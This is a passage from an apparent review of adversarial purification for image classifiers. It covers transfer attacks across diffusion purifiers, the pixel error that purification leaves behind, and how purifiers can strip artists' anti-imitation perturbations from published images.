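Keeping a purifier's weights secret may not help much either. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, computed attacks through one DDIM purifier and tried them on eight others, including DiffPure, JPEG compression and simple filters, all with the same classifier. At 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. Zhou and colleagues had found that attacks on APE-GAN and the guided denoiser transferred much less to their own purifier. The newer attack averages over random noise, which may favor perturbations that survive many kinds of cleaning.

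### Purifiers that act last

A purified picture can receive the right label without closely matching the original. Judging by the pixel error in Huang and colleagues' image-quality tests, purified pictures typically differed from the originals by about 13 gray levels with DBLP and 16 with DiffPure. Their default attack changes no pixel value by more than 4, so purification left the pictures farther from the originals than the attack had. DBLP's output was slightly closer to the attacked pictures than to the originals.

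This matters more when someone wants the picture itself. Some artists and photographers add faint perturbations to their work before publishing it, to make it harder for generative AI models to imitate or edit. Anyone who wants to use the work anyway can run it through a purifier first. In this case, the person adding the perturbation is the defender and the person running the purifier is the attacker.

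The order of moves also changes. An attacker facing a fixed purifier can study it and compute a new perturbation through it, whereas an artist has to choose the perturbation before publication and cannot change it in copies that people have already downloaded. Those people can try several purifiers, wait for a better one, or, if the protection tool is public, train one on pairs of protected and unprotected pictures. The artist can prepare only for known purifiers. A purifier that fails against a white-box attacker may therefore still be good enough to remove protection from published images.
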